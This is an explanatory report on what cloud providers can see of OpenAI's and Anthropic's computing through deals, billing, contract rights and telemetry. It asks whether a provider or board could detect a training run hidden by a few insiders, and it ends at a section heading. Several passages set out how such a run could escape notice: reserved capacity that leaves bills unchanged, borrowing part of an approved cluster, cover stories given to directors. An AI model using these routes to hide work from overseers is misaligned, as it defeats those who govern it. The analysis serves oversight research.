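# What cloud providers can see of AI laboratories' computing work

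## How AI laboratories rent computing, and why the owner's knowledge matters

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware that trains and runs their models. They rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which own data centres and sell the use of the machines inside them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of chips equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip), and Anthropic about 1.2 million.

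An AI laboratory usually does its most closely guarded work on machines owned by another company. The owner bills the laboratory, repairs the machines and talks to the laboratory's engineers. What the owner learns from this matters for competition, because it may also be a rival. It also matters for whether a laboratory could train a powerful model in secret.

### Accelerators, clusters and training runs

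A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists largely of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. Training sets the weights. The model processes a batch of data, and a program measures how far off its predictions were and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats with each new batch, and one continuous computation of this kind is called a training run. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), equivalent to roughly 112 million novels according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

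The arithmetic is mostly a vast amount of multiplication and addition, much of which can be done at the same time. Accelerators are chips suited to this kind of work. Nvidia's GPUs began as graphics chips, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips were designed for AI. No single chip could finish a large run in a useful time, so engineers divide the work among many. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a single computer, often with several accelerators, and a cluster as a group of linked nodes that can work on one task. The accelerators have to keep exchanging intermediate results during the run. With the technology of 2024, that meant putting them close together, and the largest models needed tens of thousands in one facility, with an electricity supply to match.

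Inference is the use of the finished model to answer prompts. It needs the same kinds of chip as training, and a laboratory can use a rented cluster for one large training run, several small ones, or serving users. Engineers call any such task a workload.

AI laboratories use most of their research computing to try out designs, train small versions that they then discard, and refine existing models, rather than for the runs that produce famous models. Epoch AI estimated that experiments and other research took more of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 than the final training runs did. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, used the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering to report that the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, and $2.4 billion on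 computing for customers.

A hidden run would thus be one of many jobs. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100 equivalents could carry out dozens of runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at the same time. One such run would have used at most a few per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. A project at the current frontier would be harder to hide among other work, because the computing used for frontier runs grew four- to fivefold a year at least until early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

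### Why laboratories rent, and from whom

AI laboratories rent computing mainly because of cost. Heim and colleagues point to the large upfront price of the infrastructure and to economies of scale: a provider buys chips, land, power and cooling in bulk and spreads the cost over many customers. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies, and a young laboratory has no such profits to draw on. Laboratories also could not buy some chips. When FTC staff wrote their report, developers could use the accelerators designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft only through those companies' clouds. In addition, the providers had invested in the laboratories on terms that returned much of the money to the providers as cloud spending.

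As a result, a few companies own most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Renting divides control of the machines between the provider and the customer. The provider guards the building, maintains the hardware and the network, and can grant or cut off an account's access. The customer chooses the software and the data, and decides which of its employees may log in.

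Some laboratories depend much less on outside providers. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sit inside parent companies that mostly own their AI computing, so a laboratory and its machines usually have the same owner. Meta still rents some computing, and from late 2025 it signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic is becoming somewhat more independent, with plans for its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Partners will still secure the sites and the power, manage the buildings and lease Anthropic the computing, so other companies will remain close to its computing work.

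The FTC studied three partnerships, which it chose because press reports showed they were the largest of their kind: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. By January 2025 they had involved more than $20 billion in investment, and FTC staff noted that all three providers also develop AI models and products. One provider wrote in its documents that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Forlini reports that Anthropic raised a similar concern in its October 2026 prospectus, warning investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs, which could inform their strategies against it.

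Because of this rivalry, a provider has reason to be curious about its customer's plans, and the customer has just as much reason to insist on barriers.

### A project hidden from the board

Suppose a few people at a laboratory want to train a model without the rest of the company knowing. They could restrict the code to a small group, enter the run in the internal schedule under the name of an approved experiment, and present its cost to the directors as ordinary research. A board oversees strategy and approves budgets, but it relies heavily on executives to explain what the computing is for, and the executives may be the ones hiding the project.

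But the machines may belong to Microsoft or Amazon, which keep their own records. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find the billing records in particular very hard or impossible to alter. Do these records make the owner a second party that knows about the secret project? And would the owner know anything that sets the project apart from the legitimate work around it?

Heim and colleagues addressed a related problem, proposing that governments use cloud providers as intermediaries in regulating AI, partly because AI companies' own reports may be unreliable. Under their scheme, providers would check who a customer is and whether its workload matches its description. A secret project at a well-known laboratory could pass these checks, because the account is genuine, the laboratory pays the bill, and everyone expects it to train large models. To detect the project, the provider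 would have to notice that the laboratory's own board had not approved it, which is a much more unusual thing to check.

It helps to divide a provider's knowledge into four levels:

1. That capacity is in use. For example, billing records show 20,000 accelerators running around the clock for six weeks.
2. What type of work it does. The power draw and network traffic of those accelerators resemble training more than inference.
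3. What the customer is building. The run will produce a model for finding weaknesses in software, say, and has nothing to do with the next chatbot.
4. Who ordered it and why. The chief executive and four engineers started the run, and they have told the directors that the machines are serving customers.

Providers already have the capacity figures because they need them for billing. They also collect measurements such as power use for maintenance, and Heim and colleagues concluded that these would probably let a provider tell large-scale training from inference. However, Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could not verify the customer's code or training data without direct access to them. Machine records show little about who ordered a run. Providers do hold names, email addresses and user names of people at customer organisations, which might in some cases show whose account started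 a job, but not whether the board had agreed to it.

The levels need not come in order. For example, a support engineer may learn what a customer is building by hearing in a meeting what a new model is for, without ever having looked at a power graph.

A provider could also know that a cluster was busy, that it was being used for training, and even what was being trained, without suspecting anything, because the directors might have approved the project. Its secrecy would become apparent only if somebody compared the provider's information with what the board believed. In principle, then, the right director could discover a secret project from quite crude information, even if the provider had held much more detailed information for months without becoming alarmed.

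### Observable, permitted, noticed

A statement such as "Amazon can see what Anthropic is doing" could mean that Amazon is technically able to observe the work, that it is allowed to look, or that someone there has actually noticed it.

When a cluster's power draw jumps one Friday night and stays high for a month, the provider's sensors record the change, so it is observable. Staff are allowed to look at the readings because they have to keep the building running. But if the cooling system can handle the load and the customer pays, they may never look.

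The provider owns the disks that hold a laboratory's training code and controls the building, so a determined employee might find a way to some of the code. But Heim and colleagues report that providers typically cannot retain or inspect customers' code and data, and that this is by design. "By design" covers both rules, which forbid the provider to look but leave it able to, and engineering such as encryption, which may remove that ability.

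What a provider knows also depends on what it chooses to measure. For example, some providers use tools that record how hard each accelerator is working. Others could collect this information but don't.

Noticing requires a person, or at least a program that alerts one. Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish record keeping, which involves no active processing, from verification, in which the provider checks something. Most of what a provider has on a customer comes from record keeping. Even a fact that someone has noticed may stay in one department. FTC staff ended their study with open questions, including how providers share information between their AI development arms, investment divisions and cloud teams. Although headlines call them all "Microsoft", a technician, an account manager and a chief executive there may know entirely different things about OpenAI.

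### The FTC report as evidence

Much of the public evidence about how these relationships work comes from the FTC's January 2025 staff report. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission order companies to answer questions even when it has no law-enforcement purpose. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked for the agreements, the strategy behind them, and material on oversight rights and the topics of regular meetings. The companies supplied information until September 2024.

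The report is especially valuable because it draws on documents that companies were compelled to provide. Internal memos have to be useful to colleagues, so they tend to be more candid than press releases, which tell the public what the partners want it to hear. In one internal document, a provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

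The FTC study has considerable weaknesses, however. Staff blacked out passages and removed names to protect trade secrets, and many findings concern "at least one" partnership, so readers often cannot tell which provider or laboratory a finding is about. Such a finding shows that a practice existed in one or more of the three partnerships, but not that it was common. The staff also warned against extending their analysis to all relationships between providers and developers. The study did not cover Oracle or CoreWeave.

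The staff also did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the views in the report are theirs rather than the commission's. They were studying competition and wanted to know what a provider might gain over its rivals. The orders did not cover whether a provider would recognise a project that the customer's own board knew nothing about, so the absence of such a case from the report is weak evidence in either direction.

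Finally, the documents are more than two years old and describe partnerships from a time when each laboratory had only one or two main cloud providers. Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in the period that the staff examined, but OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic now rents from Microsoft and SpaceX as well as from Amazon and Google.

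## The deals: investment, prepaid computing and exclusivity

In all three partnerships the FTC studied, a cloud company bought a stake in an AI developer, and the developer committed to spend a large part of the investment on that company's cloud. FTC staff called this circular spending.

In a hypothetical deal, a provider pays $1 billion for shares in a laboratory, which promises to spend the whole sum on the provider's machines over three years. The provider gets the cash back in instalments as the laboratory trains and runs its models, and books each instalment as cloud revenue. If the chips, power and staff cost the provider $600 million, it has in effect paid $600 million for shares priced at $1 billion. It also has a large customer to show its own investors. FTC staff described the same effect, in which the provider makes part of its investment in computing and so may stand to lose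 less.

One provider judged in an internal document that it faced little risk even if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the machines to others or use them itself. Another listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. FTC staff concluded from the documents that several of the companies may have seen the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one company had told the public that separate teams decided on them.

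These commitments specify very little about the work. A laboratory can spend the money on training, inference, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or data storage. Tracking how much of a commitment remains tells a provider how fast the laboratory is spending, but not what it is using the services for.

By January 2025, according to public statements and press reports that FTC staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The public knew less about what the two labs had promised to spend in return. OpenAI had committed to spend "billions" with Microsoft. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon, not counting any commitment attached to Amazon's latest $4 billion investment, and at least $3 billion with Google.

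The commitments have since far outgrown the investments. A laboratory now has to pay most of its computing bill from sales and other investors' money, so the 2026 contracts are less "circular" than the earlier ones and closer to very large advance orders.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, when the two companies agreed to develop supercomputing technology together. They reaffirmed the arrangement in January 2023, and Microsoft announced that its cloud, Azure, would power all of OpenAI's workloads, including research. If that held in practice, a secret project at OpenAI would have had to run on Microsoft's machines or on hardware OpenAI had obtained outside the agreement.

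Exclusivity also covered the sale of models. FTC staff found that in at least one of the partnerships, the developer effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud on par with those it sold directly, so it could not sell a new model directly before offering it there. Such a term gives the provider early notice of any model the laboratory means to sell, but not of one that a few insiders never intend to release.

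In October 2025, the month OpenAI restructured, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of Azure services, roughly 18 times the Microsoft investment that FTC staff had listed. Lu (陆, 2026) gives a lower figure for that investment in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Citing Microsoft's filings, Lu reports that the company had put in $11.9 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of June 2026.

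Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their agreement in April 2026, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026). OpenAI may now offer all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products should appear on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot or does not want to support them. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

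By then OpenAI had already taken some of its computing to other providers, under the Google and Amazon contracts of 2025 and February 2026. The April agreement mainly ended Azure's exclusive hold on some of the products OpenAI sells to software developers. Amazon announced in February that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, so it now backs both of the leading independent laboratories, as Microsoft does.

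Microsoft still receives a great deal of money from OpenAI. Lu reports that Microsoft's commercial agreements with OpenAI brought in $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026. At the end of that month, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion. The revenue figure combines payments for computing with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, and analysts would like to know the split. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter on AI companies' finances, that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft.

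### Anthropic and its suppliers

Amazon and Anthropic signed a much larger deal in April 2026. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and secured up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Amazon would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Including the earlier $8 billion, Amazon's investment would total at most $33 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic agreed to spend.

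Google's position has changed even more since the FTC report. *Anthropic's Compute Speedrun*, a newsletter by the commentator saanyaojha, reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, is investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic. The technology outlet The Information put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, according to The Decoder's *anthropic commits 200 billion to google cloud over five years*. Anthropic's filings give a contractual minimum of $121.3 billion. The two figures may count different things, since Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out a further $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to pay for Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031.

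The filings are Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, and the later amendments. Anthropic filed the first version on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), an analysis for a markets newsletter, takes the terms for the three big clouds from the 2 November amendment. The SpaceX terms come from Forlini and from *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

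| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less, and can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel over a breach by Microsoft, or drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
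| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Press totals for all of Anthropic's commitments vary with the date and with what each writer counted. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion from the October filing, and Kahn counted up to $750 billion, including chip leases. The final prospectus lists about $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About $213.8 billion may not be paid, by Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the November amendment, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or belongs to contracts that one side may end.

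Between May and October 2026, Anthropic signed deals with SpaceX to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. The deals cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments, about half of its spending on computing and infrastructure. It told investors that this computing cost significantly more than comparable long-term capacity. Anthropic did not name the seller, but SpaceX reported almost the same sum from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

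Anthropic told investors that it depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Forlini quotes its warning that these companies, which also need computing for their own AI products, might "prioritize their own compute needs". All three are also shareholders in Anthropic and buy its models. Anthropic later added to its prospectus that if financing fails for suppliers that rely on borrowed money, capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive. It has built software that distributes its workloads among different providers' chips, partly to reduce its dependence on any one supplier.

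Large investments have not given these suppliers votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a class of stock, Class N, that has no voting rights except where the law requires them and belongs mainly to "strategic business partners". In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that ownership is capped at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion in September 2026, more than twice what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, including Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of Class N shares when it went public in November. Amazon could therefore own a tenth of Anthropic and still have no vote on the directors whom a secret project would deceive.

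The investors do attach conditions to their money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under contracts filed with Anthropic's S-1, Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, and part of Amazon's funding depends on capacity. Google and Amazon therefore have a reason to count Anthropic's sales and the chips it receives, but neither number changes when Anthropic moves machines from one training project to another.

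### What a new training run adds to the bill

Laboratories can pay for computing in several ways, and these differ greatly in whether a new project leaves a trace on the provider's bill.

| Form of supply | What the laboratory pays for | Effect of one more run |
|---|---|---|
| On-demand rental | Each hour that it uses an accelerator | The bill rises |
| Reserved capacity | A set number of machines for a set period | None, if the run fits |
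| A cluster or site built for one customer | The whole installation, usually for years | None, if the run fits |
| Cloud credits | Computing, with credits in place of cash | The balance falls faster if the credits pay for metered use |
| A leased building with the customer's own machines | Space, power and cooling | Possibly a higher electricity charge |

A hidden run that occupied 20,000 accelerators for six weeks would use about 20 million accelerator-hours (20,000 accelerators × 24 hours × 42 days). At an assumed on-demand price of $3 per accelerator-hour, it would add about $60 million to the laboratory's bills, and the increase would begin and end with the run. The provider may not know what the machines were doing, but both it and the laboratory's finance department would have a record of a new charge, with dates and a quantity, that somebody could ask about.

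Now suppose the laboratory has reserved 200,000 accelerators for three years. FTC staff found that Google publicly advertised a discount of around 56% on certain AI machines for a three-year commitment, which would cut the assumed price to $1.32 an hour. The laboratory owes about $193 million a month for the whole block. Its insiders assign a tenth of the machines to the secret project for six weeks, and other experiments wait. The monthly bill is the same before, during and after the run.

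Most of a laboratory's computing is likely to come under terms of this second sort, because of discounts and because AI chips are scarce. FTC staff found that some of the discounts the partners received were significantly larger than certain advertised ones. With on-demand rental, a customer can in principle assemble machines in seconds without any action by the provider's staff. But some AI developers reportedly waited months for servers with AI chips in 2023, and nobody can count on finding 20,000 idle accelerators. A laboratory that wanted that many at short notice would probably have to ask for them, and the provider's staff would learn from the request that something new was starting.

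Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of a much larger revenue a year later. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, attributes the improvement to costs that did not rise and fall with demand, because Anthropic had committed to the capacity in advance. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they consume, so its charges to a business go up when that business starts a large new project with Claude. Anthropic's suppliers see no such increase when it starts a project on machines it has already reserved.

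The SpaceX arrangement is only a partial exception. It is short-term by the standards of these contracts, but Anthropic still takes large blocks of capacity for months, at a monthly rate that depends on how much SpaceX has delivered. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would give up this supply first once cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If Anthropic kept the machines longer than it needed them for its declared purposes, SpaceX would have some evidence of a hidden project, though Claude might just have had more users than expected.

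### Minimum spending is different from reserved machines

Under its contracts with Google and Amazon, Anthropic must spend a minimum amount and pay any shortfall. A spending minimum can affect the bill differently from reserving particular machines, because the provider may still meter what the customer uses.

Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon averages about $11 billion a year over the contract. Suppose, for simplicity, that the companies settle once a year and that Anthropic uses $10 billion of metered services. It then owes another $1 billion to reach the minimum. If a hidden run adds $60 million of usage, the metered part rises to $10.06 billion, the shortfall drops to $940 million, and Anthropic still pays $11 billion. A director who looked only at the total would not notice the run, but someone at Amazon with the itemised usage could find the extra $60 million. Above the minimum,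 every additional hour would add to the bill, as it does with on-demand rental.

Outsiders cannot tell how often this situation arises. A minimum-spend contract may largely cover reserved machines, which would leave little metered use to itemise. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements among its exhibits, including prices per group of chips and the units of capacity behind Amazon's funding. The suppliers' filings do not provide the missing details. Alphabet disclosed a $20 billion commitment but called the other party only "a private company", and Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic and the other company named each other in only four of 18 business relationships.

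In any case, $60 million is about 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in the first half of 2026, so it would be easy to overlook even on an itemised bill.

### Dedicated sites, credits and leased buildings

When a provider builds a cluster for one customer, it gets its clearest information before anything runs there. To order the chips, network and electricity supply, it has to know roughly how big the cluster will be and when the customer wants it, and from the size it can estimate the largest run the site could support. Once the site is open, the rent is the same whatever the laboratory runs, so it doesn't show how the cluster is used. Insiders would therefore do better to borrow part of a cluster the laboratory had ordered for its next public model than to order their own, because a new order would involve a great many people in both companies.

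When a laboratory uses credits to pay for metered computing, the provider keeps a running balance, which falls faster when a big new run begins. The laboratory sends no cash, so if its treasurer tracks money leaving the bank, they could miss a project that is plain in the provider's ledger.

Anthropic's financing from the chipmaker Broadcom resembles credits in that Anthropic can use it only to pay rent on leased equipment. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash for the rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but the subsidiary owes quarterly fees for having the equipment, so a secret run would not make the debt grow faster. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Broadcom's leases at $161.2 billion, a considerable part of Anthropic's supply.

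A laboratory that puts its own machines in a rented building gives the landlord even less information. A landlord can charge for floor space and electricity without counting accelerators, whereas a cloud provider has to count machines or hours to work out its charges. If the lease charges for electricity by the meter, the bill rises when idle machines start work, but it may barely change when a secret run replaces another job on machines that were already busy.

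Anthropic's data-centre plan, Anthropic Direct, partly follows this model, but the company will lease the chips rather than own them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. As Anthropic does more of its computing this way, it will depend less on companies that bill for cloud services, and fewer of its runs will appear in a cloud provider's usage records.

### Who else might notice the missing machines

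Prepaid capacity also gives people inside the laboratory one less reason to ask questions. If insiders rented machines on demand, they would need $60 million of new spending, which someone in finance would have to approve or overlook. With reserved machines, the company has agreed to the spending before the secret project exists, so the insiders only need control over who uses the machines.

But nobody else can use the machines they take. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for capacity after Anthropic underestimated demand for Claude Code, its programming tool. saanyaojha says that usage grew 80-fold over the year to early 2026 and that Anthropic was limiting how much customers could use Claude Code. During such a shortage, a research team whose experiments keep being delayed has more reason to be suspicious than a provider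 that is paid as usual.

If the project outgrew the capacity already on order, its backers would have to buy more, and the provider would know about it. The backers could say that the machines were for Claude's users, and in 2026 such a request would have been ordinary.

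## What the contracts entitle a provider to be told

An ordinary cloud customer gives its provider a name, contact details and a way to pay. The provider has no right to see the customer's unreleased products or to advise its managers. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their main providers much wider rights because the providers were also investing in them and wanted to sell their models or build on them. A provider could use these rights to learn what a laboratory is building, which it can't tell from the size of the laboratory's bill.

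### Advice, notice and weekly figures

FTC staff found that at least one of the three partnerships they studied let the provider's executives consult with the laboratory or advise it, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The staff said providers had used these rights to differing degrees. They redacted the subjects on which one provider had a say.

A clause about "important decisions" probably covers matters such as a sale of the company or a large new investment. A laboratory with dozens of training runs under way is unlikely to notify its provider of each one. The provider might learn of a secret project through the clause if the project needed a formal corporate step, such as a new loan or subsidiary. But the board would normally hear about such a step too, so the insiders would try to avoid it.

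Consultation is more flexible, since an executive can ask about anything. But the laboratory's managers answer the questions, and in the case considered here some of them are hiding the project. A provider's executive who asked what a busy cluster was for would get the same cover story as the directors. The answer would at least be on record, so someone could later compare it with what the directors were told.

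Providers also receive some information without asking for it. At least one partnership's contract explicitly required the companies to exchange financial and performance information. At least one provider could see customer numbers and other data for the laboratory's own API, the interface through which businesses send requests to its models. One provider looked at weekly revenue trends. One company described a laboratory's financial information as "very sensitive".

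These figures are valuable to a rival, but nearly all of them concern sales. A model that a few insiders keep to themselves has no customers, so it could appear only in the costs, and only if the laboratory broke down its research spending in far more detail than a provider needs to judge its investment.

The technical rights look more promising. FTC staff found that multiple partnerships gave the provider access to some of the laboratory's core technology, a category in which they included models, training methods and source code. In certain cases the provider could also test the technology or sell it. The documents described direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Early in one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among the things the two companies might share. (Pretraining is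 the first and usually largest stage of training.)

The providers had good reason to use these rights. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and at least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another internal document described a risk of providers "cloning" their partners' research. But a company that wants to copy good models will ask about the ones it has heard of, and it has no commercial reason to check whether the list is complete.

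### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft and OpenAI have published more about their terms than the other partners. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had rights to use OpenAI's intellectual property, "inclusive of model and infrastructure", in products such as its Copilot assistant.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers, saw the contracts while investigating whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes an exclusive licence, with exceptions, and "disclosure obligations" that OpenAI owed Microsoft. The published decision redacts what OpenAI had to disclose, which is unfortunate because a duty to disclose could matter more for a secret project than the licence.

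The companies gave a fuller account in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft's stake came to about 27%. Microsoft (2025) distinguished "research IP" from other intellectual property, defining research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems". Its example was models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use.

| OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
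|---|---|
| Models and products | Through 2032, including models built after artificial general intelligence, with "appropriate safety guardrails" |
| Confidential development methods | Through 2030, or until an expert panel verifies artificial general intelligence if that comes first |
| Models meant only for research or internal use | The same as for development methods |
| Architecture, weights, and inference and fine-tuning code of other models | Microsoft keeps its rights, because these are not research IP |
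| Data-centre hardware and software | Microsoft keeps its rights, because these are not research IP |
| Consumer hardware | None |

On paper, Microsoft had rights to the kind of model that a secret project would produce, but those rights would end sooner than its rights to the models behind ChatGPT. If OpenAI finished two models in 2031, one for sale and one for its own researchers, Microsoft would have the right to use only the first.

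The boundary depends on what OpenAI intends, which can change. OpenAI might train a model for sale, decide that it is too dangerous or too expensive to release, and keep it for internal work. It might also build a model for its own engineers and start selling it a year later. Microsoft's statement does not specify who decides which category a model belongs to, or when. The insiders behind a hidden model could call it internal, and nobody outside their group would know enough to disagree.

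In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would keep a licence to OpenAI's IP "for models and products" through 2032, but it did not mention research IP. The October terms on research probably still stand, since the companies presented the new deal as an amendment and had no need to repeat unchanged terms. But they may have dropped the research rights, in which case Microsoft no longer has a claim to models that OpenAI keeps inside the company. An outsider cannot be sure without seeing the contract.

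Microsoft gave up another source of information in October 2025. When it loosened its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing in January 2025, it kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new orders for computing capacity before going elsewhere. (OpenAI's API stayed exclusively with Microsoft.) The right was meant to protect Microsoft's sales, but it also let Microsoft learn that an order existed and how large it was. Since October, OpenAI has been able to buy a new cluster from another provider without offering Microsoft the business, and it could use that cluster for a secret project too large for its existing machines.

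### What a declaration of AGI would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It was also a term in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, and large sums of money depended on it.

Under the older contract, OpenAI's board alone could declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft could then keep using existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Reaching a financial threshold could have the same effect. TechRepublic describes the threshold as a level of profitability, while heise's *Microsoft and OpenAI agree on new partnership rules* puts it at $100 billion of revenue.

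The October 2025 agreement greatly reduced what Microsoft would lose if OpenAI declared AGI. An independent panel of experts now had to verify the claim, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products even if the panel agreed. AGI would still end the exclusivity of those rights and Azure's exclusivity for OpenAI's API, and the panel's confirmation would end the revenue-share agreement. Confirmation before the end of 2030 would also end Microsoft's rights to research IP, including internal models.

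In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and partners, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the October terms still applied and that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged. The April amendment then provided that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, took this phrase to mean that the AGI clause was finished. That is a natural reading for the payments, but a panel's verdict might still end Microsoft's rights to research.

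A project hidden from the board could not trigger any of these provisions. The directors cannot declare that OpenAI has built AGI if they have never heard of the model, and the insiders cannot submit it to a panel of outside experts without revealing it. If Microsoft still holds its research rights, they would cover the hidden model, but Microsoft could not use them because it would not know the model existed.

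The older clause gave executives a reason to be open with their own board. If they wanted to keep a very powerful model from Microsoft, only the directors could cut off Microsoft's access.

### Amazon and Google at Anthropic

Anthropic's two largest cloud investors, Amazon and Google, own large stakes in the company but have little formal power over it. When the shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon could exceed its 12% cap because the cap limits when it may convert its notes into shares, not how many shares it may hold. Google had no board seat and no right to send an observer, according to a New York Times report on court filings, quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler.

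Google has a right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on "significant business issues", according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). This right comes from a side letter, a separate agreement alongside the main contracts. The published version of the CMA document redacts examples of those issues and two further items in the list of Google's rights. Other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar consultation rights, so Google did not get this right by being a cloud provider.

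Google and Anthropic signed the first version of the side letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights in it only in April 2024, during a separate inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Amazon may also have substantial rights to information that the public has not seen.

Some contracts became public when Anthropic listed its shares. Rijo found five contracts on financing among the exhibits, which Anthropic had signed with Google, Broadcom and Amazon's cloud business, as well as an agreement on investors' rights. Investors' rights agreements commonly entitle large shareholders to see a company's accounts and budgets while it is private. This right usually ends when the company lists, and the shareholders can then read the same quarterly accounts as the public.

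The providers, which are also Anthropic's rivals, learn more about its business by reselling Claude. Lichtenberg reports that roughly 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud companies' marketplaces between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic told investors that these arrangements give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" on their platforms.

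### What the CMA meant by influence

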